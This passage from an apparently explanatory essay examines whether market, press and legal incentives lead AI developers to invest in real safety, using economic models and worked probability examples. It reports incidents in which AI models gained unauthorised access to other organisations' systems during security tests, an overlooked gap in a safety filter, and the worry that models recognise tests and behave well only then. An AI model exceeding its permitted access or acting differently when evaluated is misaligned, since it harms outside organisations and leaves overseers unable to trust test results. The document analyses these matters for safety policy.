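Their real examples suggest that the press is strongest when a failure is publicly visible or documented. Google improved its AI search summaries after one recommended putting glue on pizza, which anyone could see. After Vox reported on contract clauses that stopped departing staff from criticising OpenAI, which a document proved, the company removed them. A journalist would find it much harder to establish that a laboratory's alignment research was a sham, and would probably need help from someone inside. In the model, unsafe products also harm the people who use them, but if a catastrophe would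 hurt everyone, one user would gain very little by paying to find out which developer is careless.

### What business customers will pay for

Businesses that build on a developer's model have a more direct reason to care about its safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms. A travel agency, for instance, might use a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency pays for the mistake. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

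Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its work. Suppose safety training would cost the developer 60 and save its customers 100. If it could negotiate fees that captured only half of that saving, it would get 50 and wouldn't do the training. This can happen even when customers know exactly how safe the model is, so better detection wouldn't solve the problem.

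In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment. A strict minimum also lowers profits, which may slow adoption or cause the developer to leave the market. Tsoy limits the analysis to smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. These smaller errors happen often enough for customers to notice when a developer's safety work is cosmetic, but customers might have no bad experience to act on before a rare disaster.

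### When sincere safety work fails

A grocer who pays for a cage-free barn can check how the hens are kept, but an AI developer may sincerely spend heavily on safety and not know whether it has succeeded. This is probably the most serious objection to applying signaling models to AI, because even perfect proof that a developer is sincere wouldn't prove that its models are safe.

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which this search missed and the company found only after gathering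 transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A commentary on the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated safety filter that it had previously overlooked.

A developer that wanted only to appear safe would have had little reason to search so widely. But for months the company's safeguards hadn't worked as it believed, and no test of its motives would have revealed that. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would reassure both a sincere developer and an honest auditor.

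Suppose that real investment makes a model safe 60% of the time and cosmetic measures never do. If 30% of developers make the real investment and observers can't tell which, a claim of safety is true 18% of the time. Perfect separation of the two groups raises that to 60% for developers who really invest, but 40% of their claims are still wrong. If real investment worked only 20% of the time, separation would raise the figure from 6% to 20%, and better safety methods would help observers more than better signals.

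A good safety record may not help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones either. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a careless developer with similar models could have had an equally clean record. The difference between the two developers would show only as models became more capable.

The objection also complicates punishment. Suppose honest work fails 40% of the time, inspectors notice half of all failures, and the law punishes every failure they notice. A committed developer then faces a 20% chance of punishment. In the reference game, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, any penalty above 325 drove committed firms out. California's good-faith exemption avoids this, but it also gives an insincere developer a defence that prosecutors may be unable to defeat without internal records of what the developer knew.

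Punishing every failure would also discourage developers from looking for failures. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had no fourth incident to disclose. It seems better to reserve the heaviest penalties for concealing a known failure or skipping a promised check, since records can prove either and a sincere developer can avoid both.

Sincerity still matters for decisions that outsiders can't observe, such as whether to report a failure nobody else has noticed. But it can't replace tests of the safeguards themselves. Those tests would be useful even if every developer were known to be sincere, because a developer can learn something new from them, a point Kartik and colleagues made about product tests.
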